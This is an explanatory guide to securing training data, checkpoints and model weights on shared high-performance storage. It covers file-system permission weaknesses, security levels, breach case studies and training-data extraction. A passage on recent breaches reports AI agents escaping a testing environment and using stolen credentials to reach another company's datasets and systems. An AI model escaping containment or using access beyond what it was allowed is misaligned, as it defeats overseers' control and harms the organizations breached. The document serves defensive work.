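# Protecting training data, model weights and checkpoints in shared high-performance storage

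## What a training cluster stores, and where

An AI training cluster is a group of computers, from a few dozen to several thousand, that train one model together. Each computer, or compute node, typically holds four or eight graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic. All the nodes need to read the same training data and save their progress to the same place, so the cluster has a large, fast storage system that every node can use at once. This arrangement comes from high-performance computing (HPC), the practice of running weather models and physics simulations on supercomputers. The habit of letting many research groups or customers use one machine also comes from HPC.

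A tenant is a user, project or customer whose data the others on the same system should not see. File permissions and configuration keep tenants apart, and when those fail, one tenant can read another's files. That tenant could then copy a model that cost millions to train, or personal data in a training set. Any protection has to start from an inventory of what is stored, including the copies that a training job leaves in places nobody intended.

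### The files

A training cluster first stores raw data, such as web pages, books, code and images. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), where data gathering typically produces many small files in mixed formats. Language models process text as numbers, so a program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes each one as a number. The result is usually 4 to 100 times smaller than the raw data and is stored in larger files, called shards. Anyone with the same tokenizer can turn the numbers back into text, so a tokenized shard needs the same protection as its source.

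The cluster also stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which training can resume after a crash. A full checkpoint holds the weights plus the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Every full checkpoint therefore contains a usable copy of the model from that step, and one from the last days of a run is nearly as good as the finished model.

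The remaining data is small by comparison but still poses risks. Logs record errors, speeds and file paths, and even a file's name or size can reveal sensitive information. Shared storage also holds container images (packages of software that a job runs inside) and caches of compiled code, and anyone who can alter these can change what another tenant's job does.

### The places

An object store, such as Amazon's S3, keeps each file as a whole item under a name, and programs fetch it with requests over the network. S3 is durable and grows easily, but it is too slow when thousands of processes need an answer within milliseconds. For that reason, *Advancing Heliophysics and Space Weather Modeling through Open Science* (2026) recommends using S3 for long-term storage and a parallel file system for computation, with data transferred between them at the start and end of each job.

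A parallel file system is storage software that spreads files over many servers so that many machines can read and write at once. Common examples are Lustre, which is open source, and IBM's Storage Scale. Users see an ordinary directory that is available on every node. Sites often run it as scratch, meaning large, fast space for temporary files that they delete on a schedule. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that this deletion forces users to move their results to slower campaign storage, which keeps data for years, or to an archive, which keeps it for decades and may use tape. It adds that HPC sites often do not back up user data by default and leave users to keep their own copies. This is reasonable given the volumes, but it means that the backups of a valuable model may be stored wherever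 one researcher found space.

Node-local storage is closer to the processors. It consists of the drives or memory inside one compute node, which successive jobs use in turn. Some nodes have no drives, but all have memory. The operating system keeps recently used file contents in a part of memory called the page cache. On Linux, the directory /dev/shm looks like a disk folder but is held entirely in memory, which makes it convenient for holding data temporarily before it is moved elsewhere.

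Real systems have several of these. When researchers trained the open Swiss language model Apertus on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, it had 5 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes) of flash scratch, 100 PB of disk scratch and a separate system for home directories. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project put datasets on flash, because training needs many small reads that must finish quickly, and checkpoints on disk, because they are written in long, steady streams. The project's sensitive files were therefore on two file systems with separate settings.

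### How a read works, and which machine checks it

Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins* describes how Lustre stores and reads files. A client is a machine that mounts the file system, usually a compute node. Metadata servers hold file names, permissions and layouts, while data servers hold the contents. To read a file, the client sends an open request to a metadata server, which checks the permissions and returns the layout, a list of the storage targets that hold each stretch of the file. The client then fetches those stretches directly from the data servers, in parallel. The design scales because the contents never pass through the metadata server.

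By default, Lustre stores a whole file on one storage target. Striping, which must be requested, splits the file into chunks (4 MiB by default) and distributes them across several targets. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes tests on Polaris, a machine with 100 PB of Lustre storage, that striped every file across all 160 targets in 64 MB chunks. At that setting, a 22 GB dataset shard would be split into roughly 340 chunks.

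A weakness of the permission check is that it relies on the client to identify the user. The metadata server compares the file's owner and permissions with a user number and a group number, and Gouge (2024), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, explains that the client sends both numbers with the request. Users log in to compute nodes and never to the Lustre servers, so in the basic set-up the server has no independent way to tell which user is making the request. Guo and colleagues say that, for most HPC file systems, the operating system of the nodes that mount them enforces access control. This is consistent with Gouge's account because the server's comparison depends on the numbers those nodes send.

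Root, the administrator account of a machine, can bypass that machine's file permissions. According to Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*, root on any client can read, modify or delete any file in the file system unless the site turns on root squash. With root squash, the server treats requests from a client's root as coming from an unprivileged user, conventionally user ID 65534.

That blocks only requests sent as root. Someone with root on a client machine can still switch to another user's account and send requests under that user's ID. Red Hat's *File Permissions*, from an older manual, describes this problem in NFS, a simpler network file system, where root can open any file in the share this way even though root squash is on by default. The same is true of Lustre unless the site also limits which identities and directories each client may use, for instance with Lustre's nodemap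 feature.

Cloud customers commonly have root on their own virtual machines. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* states that root squash is off by default on its managed Lustre service, that the checks are "best effort", and that customers should rely on firewall rules as the main barrier. AWS's *Lustre root squash* explains that, on Amazon's equivalent service, user and group values of zero leave squashing off, and that administrators can exempt particular clients from it. To judge how safe its files are, a tenant should first check who can become root on any machine that mounts the file system, and then check the file permissions.

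### One shard and one checkpoint, followed through a job

On Alps, the Apertus team's preprocessing program read compressed dataset shards in Parquet, a table format, from Lustre and wrote tokenized files, each with a small index. Coles and colleagues report that the tokenized data came to about 63 TB in some 2,800 files of around 22 GB each. Training then ran unevenly, largely because other users' work on the same file system interfered, and the team moved the datasets to flash. Moving data between file systems means copying it and then deleting the original, and ordinary deletion frees the space without wiping it.

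Lablup's operations report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes with 504 GPUs, and the training used 60 of the nodes. At the start of a session, each node read about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into its page cache over some 25 minutes. Reads from shared storage then fell to almost nothing because the nodes used the copies in memory. Across 60 nodes, that is about 12 TB of file contents held in ordinary memory for as long as the session lasts, and possibly longer.

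The shard now has at least three copies on storage: the Parquet original, the tokenized file on its first file system (until something overwrites the freed space) and the tokenized file on flash. A team that keeps the raw download has a fourth. Every node that read the shard also has fragments of it in its page cache.

On Alps, the CPU and GPU share one memory system, and the operating system could place file caches in the GPU's own memory. A software defect then kept them there. CSCS flushed the caches before each job and refused any node on which less than 90% of GPU memory was free. It did this to stop jobs from running out of memory, not to keep data secret. But clearing only the CPU's memory between tenants would have missed the file data cached on the GPU.

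A checkpoint travels the other way, from GPU memory to the storage server. Lablup traced it through a staging buffer in /dev/shm and then the page cache. The training software allocates the buffer once and reuses it for every save, so a node's part of the latest checkpoint presumably stays in memory until the next save overwrites it. For most of that run, this took more than two hours. The checkpointing system in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) similarly reserves 80 GB of memory per node and flushes checkpoints from there to Lustre. Each of the node's four GPUs contributes 10 to 15 GB, so the reserved memory holds about one full version.

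Some teams then store another copy outside the cluster. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a scheduled job that uploads completed checkpoints to Amazon S3 in case the cluster's file system fails.

One checkpoint can be in five places: GPU memory, the staging buffer, the page cache, the shared file system and the object store. Only the copies in the file system and the object store are supposed to outlast the job, but the copies in memory can outlast it too. In some restarts, Lablup saw programs read more data than the storage server had sent, which indicates that the page cache of an earlier session was still there and in use. Both sessions belonged to the same project, so the leftover data only saved time. On a node that passes from one tenant to another, the leftover data would belong to the previous tenant. The operating system still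 applies permissions to cached contents, so an ordinary user cannot simply read them, but root can.

### How large a checkpoint is

The sizes depend on how many bytes are stored for each weight. In a common training set-up, the GPUs compute with 2-byte weights. The training software also keeps a 4-byte master copy of each weight, because rounding to 2 bytes would lose very small updates. The usual optimizer, Adam or its variant AdamW, adds two more 4-byte values per weight, which are running averages of the gradient (the direction in which the weight should move) and of its square. For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (weights), the sizes are as follows.

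| What is in the file | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer values | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |
| 100 full checkpoints | | 1.4 PB |

Published figures agree reasonably well. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for the checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14 bytes per parameter. Lablup measured about 1,295 GB per save for its 102-billion-parameter model, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. Lablup's figure may be lower because the save left out the 2-byte weights, which software can regenerate by rounding the master copy. Each parameter would then take 12 bytes, plus a little overhead.

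The number of checkpoints matters as much as their size. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion parameters, so at 14 bytes each a full checkpoint would take about 5.3 TB. Its pre-training ran for 450,000 steps with a save roughly every 250, so keeping all 1,800 checkpoints would have taken about 9.5 PB. *K2-Horizon* describes deleting older checkpoints over time and retaining milestones, usually one every 5,000 steps, which reduces the total to about 90 checkpoints and under half a petabyte. But the model's next training stage started from an average of four late checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart, three of which do not fall on a 5,000-step milestone. Teams have good reasons to keep more checkpoints than their rule suggests. Deleting a checkpoint on the cluster also does not delete a copy already sent to S3, which needs its own deletion rule.

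A thief needs only the 2 TB of weights, out of the 14 TB, to run the model, and the master copy would also work. The optimizer state is useful mainly for continuing the training. A security rule that covers "the model file" but leaves a directory of checkpoints open to other users therefore protects very little.

### What real clusters have

For some years the best-known public figures have been those in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest model of that generation on up to 16,000 GPUs, with 240 PB of storage spread over 7,500 servers. Bursts of checkpoint writes saturated the storage for short periods, which Meta describes as a major challenge. More recent public reports cover smaller systems. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a set of storage tests for AI research, used a cluster of about 8,000 GPUs, all connected to a single 8 PB appliance.

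| Source | GPUs | Shared storage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,000 | 240 PB | 2 TB/s sustained, 7 TB/s peak |
| *PRISM* | about 8,000 | 8 PB | 150 GB/s peak |
| Lablup | 504 | 2.25 PB | 700 GB/s read, 250 GB/s write (maximum) |

Lablup also reports that used space grew from about 450 to 963 TB over 55 days, mainly through checkpoints. Monitoring recorded 523 saves in that time. At 1.3 TB each, these would total about 680 TB, compared with growth of about 510 TB, so most of what the run wrote was probably still on disk at the end. The shared storage would then have held several hundred near-complete copies of the model.

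Fast storage shortens checkpoint writes, but it also lets an intruder read the weights quickly. At Meta's sustained rate, the hypothetical 14 TB checkpoint takes seven seconds to write, and on the *PRISM* appliance it takes about a minute and a half. A single node with a 200-gigabit storage link, the kind in Lablup's cluster, could in principle read 2 TB of weights in 80 seconds, though moving them out of the building would be slower.

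### Why sites share, and how NIST divides the system

Some model developers can afford private storage. For the others, sharing makes more economic sense because training uses storage in short bursts. In the main phase of Lablup's run, a save took about 18 seconds and came once every two hours and thirteen minutes, with almost no storage traffic between saves. Guo and colleagues observe that buyers size a parallel file system for a target speed, not capacity. A system fast enough for one tenant's bursts is therefore idle much of the time, and other tenants can use it then.

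Public machines are also shared because they are meant to serve many groups. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes trial services on Isambard-AI, a national AI supercomputer in Britain. One is a closed environment for medical and health research, and another hosts models for users from the UK's AI Security Institute. Ordinary batch jobs run on the same machine. The *K2-Horizon* models were also trained on a fleet shared with other workloads.

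Shared storage can reduce the number of copies. During the Apertus project, volunteers labelled data through a web application that worked directly on the stored datasets, so nobody had to copy them to a second system. But sharing also lets one project's work interfere with everyone else's. When Apertus tokenized its data, the load made the file system less available to other users for a while.

NIST SP 800-223 (Guo et al.) divides an HPC system into four zones. The access zone contains the login and data-transfer nodes and is the only zone directly connected to outside networks. Datasets come in through it, and a stolen model would most likely leave through it. The high-performance computing zone contains the compute nodes, including the page caches, staging buffers and any local drives. The data storage zone contains the parallel file systems and the campaign and archive storage. The management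 zone handles job scheduling, the configuration of every node and the system logs, and ordinary users have no direct access to it.

The map of zones is useful, but some boundaries between zones are stronger than others. According to the guide, a site cannot effectively separate administrator privileges in the storage zone from those on the computers it serves. Depending on the configuration, root access on one compute node may amount to root access on every system in all the zones. A checkpoint in a commercial object store is outside the cluster's perimeter, under a different set of accounts and keys.

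## Choosing the level of protection

A thief needs only one copy of a model and will take whichever is easiest to reach, so a team has to know where its copies are before it can decide how strongly to protect them. It also has to decide which attackers it wants to stop, because keeping out a curious user on the same cluster costs far less than keeping out an intelligence agency.

### Listing every copy

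*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, which good security around the main copy does not prevent.

An inventory should have one line for each copy, even when several copies hold the same files. The line records where the copy is, who owns it, which accounts can read it and what harm a leak would cause. The owner should be a named person with the authority to delete the copy, because a copy that belongs only to "the project" may stay on disk long after the project ends.

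The search for copies starts with the training job's configuration files, which list the directories the job reads and writes. Scheduled jobs show where files go afterwards, as with the uploads to Amazon S3 in *K2-Horizon*. The team then searches the shared file system for large files by size and owner rather than by name, since an engineer who copies a checkpoint for an experiment may well rename it. This search misses copies in node memory, on local drives, on backup tapes and at outside vendors, so someone has to ask the people who run those systems.

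To list who can read a copy, the team starts with the people the file permissions allow: the owner, the members of the file's group and, if the file is open to all, every user of the cluster. The team then adds anyone who can become root on a machine that mounts the file system, unless the site's settings block them. It also adds storage administrators and every program or outside company that holds a key to the object store.

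The table below does this for a hypothetical company that trains a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster it shares with other customers. All the names and numbers of people are invented. To save space, each row combines several copies that a real inventory would list separately.

| Asset | Copies | Owner | Who can read it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights (2 TB) | Scratch, object store, machines that serve the model | Release manager | 12 engineers, cluster administrators, the serving program | Anyone with enough GPUs can run the model, and the company cannot take it back |
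| Intermediate checkpoints (90 of 14 TB each) | Scratch, object store, node memory | Training lead | 40 people in the project group, cluster administrators, the upload job | Much the same for late checkpoints; the thief can also continue the training |
| Licensed data (5 TB) | Raw files, tokenized shards, page caches | Data lead | The same 40 people, cluster administrators | Breach of the licence and claims from the publisher |
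| Personal data (200 GB) | Raw records, tokenized shards, labelling tool | Privacy officer | The same 40 people, 25 outside labellers, cluster administrators | Harm to the people described, and legal duties to notify them |

In this example, the company has restricted the final weights to 12 engineers but left the late checkpoints, which are nearly as good, open to 40 people. The personal data is the smallest asset and would fit on a portable drive, yet it has the most readers. The rows are not fully independent, because weights can reveal some of their training data.

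Two checks show whether the inventory is reliable. Someone who did not write it repeats the search a month later and counts the copies missing from the list. The same person then logs in with an account that should have no access and tries to open one file from each row. A failed attempt proves only that this account cannot open that file from that machine, so the access test is worth repeating from several kinds of node.

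### Who might take the files

A curious co-tenant with a valid account on the same cluster and no special skill can read a checkpoint directory that is open to all users. Correct permissions stop an ordinary user, but not necessarily a customer who has root on its own virtual machine.

File permissions do not stop a criminal who has stolen an employee's or vendor's credentials, because the permissions allow that account to read the files. Keys that expire quickly or work only from certain networks make stolen credentials less useful, as do alerts on unusual reads.

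An insider already has access and knows where the copies are. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Some insiders are dishonest, but much of the harm comes from mistakes. An employee may also pass files to a foreign intelligence service without knowing it, because a recruiter can pose as someone the employee would want to help.

The storage operator is the cluster's owner or the cloud company. Its administrators can read disks, take snapshots and change the software that checks permissions. A tenant can limit this access by encrypting files with keys the operator does not hold, although a running job still has to decrypt the files somewhere. An outsider who breaks into the operator's systems may gain the same powers.

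A state can combine all of these methods and add its own, such as exploits for software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND points out that the cost of developing such an exploit doesn't reliably predict whether a state will use it, because the state can reuse it against many targets.

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The scale combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one number. It fits shared storage badly because a co-tenant may have only the skill of an OC1 attacker but already have access to the cluster, which an outside criminal gang would first have to gain. A site with shared storage should therefore record each attacker's starting access separately from the attacker's skill.

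### What recent breaches involved

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiles a timeline of Fireworks' autumn 2026 breaches from the companies' published notices. On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, including access keys that customers had stored there. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to models or datasets, but on November 9 it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

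In the other breach, on October 23, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the next day the attackers used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. According to a source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

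The reports differ on which breach exposed the datasets. Claims Journal links the datasets and incomplete models to the early October breach, while Greig lists datasets directly after describing the attack on the development machines. Both breaches may have exposed some of the datasets.

Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, and David describes how each happened:

- **Uber** had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks to use. On October 7, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not fire. Uber cut the connection two days later, after Fireworks warned it.
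- **Cursor**, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that held records of its coding agents' work. Some of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. These led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours on October 29.
- **Notion**, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of customers' chats with its AI.

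Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected, and shows how long a customer can wait to learn what a vendor has lost. Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 about a dataset that turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4, but the data had already been stolen. Two days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and Notion found the transcripts only after Fireworks supplied the affected dataset on November 8. With an inventory that included copies at vendors, Notion would have known the worst case on the first day, although the inventory would not have prevented the theft.

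Fireworks attributes the attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models. The group seems to have wanted something other than the models themselves, but it still reached partly trained weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks responded in part by suspending self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services and moving some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra storage protection.

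In July 2026, AI agents used flaws in data-processing code and then stolen credentials to reach some internal datasets at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had escaped from an OpenAI testing environment, Fortune (2026) reported. They also broke into an application at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power to many customers. Modal's technology chief told Fortune that the flaw was in a customer's code, not in Modal's platform.

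No public account of these cases describes one tenant reading another's files through a fault in a shared file system. At Uber and Cursor, the attackers used valid keys to open data in cloud storage. Modal's case involved only code. The October 24 breach at Fireworks is less clear, because the company has not explained how the attackers got from the provider's systems to the development machines. An older case is a better example of a failure in the storage settings themselves. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

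This suggests that stolen keys deserve attention before exotic attacks on the file system. But it is only weak evidence that leaks between tenants are rare. When one tenant reads another's open directory, nothing breaks and no ransom note appears, so a site that does not log reads would have no way to notice.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its levels from interviews with 32 experts and a review of published attacks. The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a method mainly when it found evidence that someone had used it.

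The experts then scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker capacities. The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only common defences. RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, then adjusted the result with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored above 1 only for state-level attackers, so up to 30 are within reach of criminal groups, insiders or weaker attackers.

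Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Weights stay on the organization's own or rented systems, with basic encryption and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never laptops; stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system; the organization prevents or searches for stray copies |
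| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, on machines that no other organization uses; staff work with the weights only through a restricted interface |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection against side channels and mathematically verified hardware |

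For shared storage, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, because at SL3 the machines that store weights cannot also serve less secure uses. RAND specifically excludes machines shared with other organizations, which are common at cloud providers. A parallel file system that puts several customers' files on the same servers fails that requirement, however carefully the site sets permissions.

Ordinary training practice also conflicts with SL3's rule about interfaces, which prevents even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. On most clusters, an engineer who can start a training job can open the checkpoint. RAND suggests replacing direct access with narrow functions that run the model forward or pass training signals back through it without handing over the weights. This would require substantial changes to the software most teams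 use.

A shared system can reach SL2, but encryption alone is not enough. RAND says that nobody should be able to copy weights into an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system, which rules out letting researchers copy checkpoints to personal scratch directories. SL2 also does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels are based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by attacking otherwise identical clusters protected at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the lists as a starting point, not a compliance standard. They are much more useful for showing that a system falls well short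 of a level than for proving that it has reached one.

### What has changed since 2024

Later work has mostly extended the framework. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack methods and five parallel levels. RAND explains that this know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, whereas an organization can gather its weights in one place. On a cluster, some of the know-how is in the training scripts and run logs stored next to the checkpoints. These files are worth listing in the inventory because they are tiny and often open to the whole project.

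RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the top level, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (SL5 Task Force) describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, who are drafting a standard and a technical plan for SL5.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field should do next. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it, even from the machine's administrator, ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. In 2024, RAND called confidential computing promising but not ready for production, and its place on a 2026 list of priorities suggests that much of the work remains. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for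 companies that sell AI security services, but neither item is among the recommendations they identify as matching their products.

Nevo, who led the 2024 report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The report's feasibility scores describe attackers as they were in 2024. An attack that needed a skilled criminal group then may now need one person and a good model. A team that chose SL2 because it expected only opportunistic attackers should therefore revisit that choice at least once a year, and should probably allow some margin.

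### NIST's overlay for high-performance computing

RAND bases the level of protection on the attacker, while NIST bases it on the system and the damage a breach would do. NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and its companion, SP 800-53B, gives a baseline set for each of low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. "Moderate" means that a breach would do serious harm, and "high" means severe or catastrophic harm. An overlay adapts one of these sets to a particular kind of system.

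NIST announced its final *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, SP 800-234, on May 4, 2026. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls, adding guidance or discussion that accounts for specialized hardware, fast networks and the need for speed (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Many of its authors work at institutions that run HPC systems, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories and NASA. That matters because operators will be tempted to turn off a control that badly slows a parallel file system.

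The overlay complements the four zones that Guo and colleagues set out in 2024. A site can use the zones to work out where a control belongs and the overlay to decide how to apply it there. The overlay covers the whole system, including datasets, whereas RAND's levels concern only the theft of weights.

One limit of the overlay, for a tenant with a valuable model, is that it is built on the moderate baseline. RAND's SL3 includes SP 800-171, a set of NIST requirements derived from the same baseline, but adds many measures specific to weights. SL4 includes the high tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. A site that follows the overlay in full may therefore still be well below SL3.

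The other limit concerns systems shared by several tenants. The 2025 draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) said that a multi-tenant system may need its own overlay. In the abstract of the final version, Guo and colleagues do not mention tenants, but they invite organizations to customize the controls for their own needs. A cloud company whose customers compete with one another has a different problem from a national laboratory whose users all work under one set of rules. The cloud company should expect to write its own rules for keeping customers separate, and its customers should ask to see them.

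### Setting a level for each asset

For each row of the inventory, the team can now name the most capable attacker it intends to stop and look up the matching level. The hypothetical company's final weights cost millions to produce, and nobody can recall them after a leak. Criminal groups and insiders are realistic threats, so the company should aim for SL3. To reach it, the company has to move the weights to its own machines or rent storage servers that no other customer uses. If it keeps them on the shared system anyway, a senior person should sign a note accepting SL2 and giving the reason.

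Late checkpoints need the same level of protection as the final weights, which makes the decision more expensive. A training run writes checkpoints to the cluster's file system every few hours for months, so the company cannot protect them by moving one file at the end and has to choose SL3 before it chooses the cluster. Checkpoints from the first days of the run are much less useful to a thief and could reasonably stay at SL2.

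RAND's levels do not cover training data, so the company has to judge how to apply them. The contract for licensed data may already specify how to store it, and where it does not, SL2 is a sensible minimum. The protection that personal data needs depends on privacy law and the potential harm to the people concerned. NIST's moderate baseline is a reasonable start for ordinary contact details, while medical records may need the high baseline. Removing personal data before it reaches the cluster is often cheaper than protecting it there, since it would otherwise be copied into the tokenized shards and page caches.

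RAND advises organizations to complete one level before they spend heavily on the next. However, an organization that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on slow items such as new buildings or hardware. Other guides also recommend the basic measures. For example, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on servers instead of local devices, restricting access by role, and encrypting weights in storage and in transit.

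To test the result, a reviewer picks one copy from each row and asks for evidence of every measure at the chosen level. For SL3, the reviewer would ask which other organizations use the machine, who could make another copy today, and whether any engineer can open the weights as a file. The copy's actual level is the highest one for which it meets every requirement, and the asset's level is that of its weakest copy. If the hypothetical company keeps its final weights on dedicated machines but sends an unencrypted backup to shared scratch every night, the weights do not even reach SL1.

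## Judging what leaked weights reveal about their training data

The theft of a checkpoint can also be a data breach, because training stores some of the data in the weights. The amount varies widely, and a thief might extract one document almost word for word but learn nothing about a million others. A team that lists weights and datasets separately in its asset inventory therefore has to decide when a checkpoint needs the same protection as its training data.

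### What an attacker can learn

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction, two terms people often use interchangeably. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower because it requires the model to generate the data as output. A model can therefore contain memorized text that nobody has yet found a way to extract.

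Membership inference attempts to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess at it. The method works because a model usually predicts its training text slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. Confirming that a record was in the training data can itself do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with one disease, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the set learns that person's diagnosis.

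Someone who queries a model through a company's service gets only what the company chooses to return. The company can limit the number of queries, log them, block outputs that match known text and hide the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A thief who runs the weights on other hardware escapes all of these controls. The thief can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given text, without waiting for it to appear in a sample. The thief can also compute gradients for chosen examples, compare one checkpoint with another, and use attacks that researchers invent years after the theft.

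### Extracting text

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that querying a model could be enough to recover text from its training data. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that they suspected of repeating training text, and confirmed that 604 did. Some of these contained people's names and contact details.

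Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a particular book a model has memorized. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Their program cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting every ten characters. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

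The test was also run on books published after the models' training data ended. Only boilerplate, such as copyright notices and popular quotations, passed the threshold, so the method rarely mistakes a lucky guess for memorization.

The table gives the share of two novels that lay within passages above a given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
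| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of Books3 passages, but practically all of *1984*. Given just "Mr. and Mrs. D", it also generated a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. An average extraction rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much text can be extracted from the books a model has memorized most.

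These are extreme results for famous books, which people copy and quote all over the web, whereas a customer's record may appear in the training data only once. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage even in Llama 3.1 70B, the most exposed model.

Exact-match tests miss some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that a model had no measured chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five edits. This matters for personal data because a medical note with one changed word is still a disclosure.

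### Telling whether a record was in the training set

The strongest membership attacks use reference models, which the attacker trains on random subsets of candidate records. For each record, the attacker measures how well the reference models trained on it predict it and how well the others do, then checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on ordinary web text for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

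The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset matched to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was only 0.553 for the billion-parameter model.

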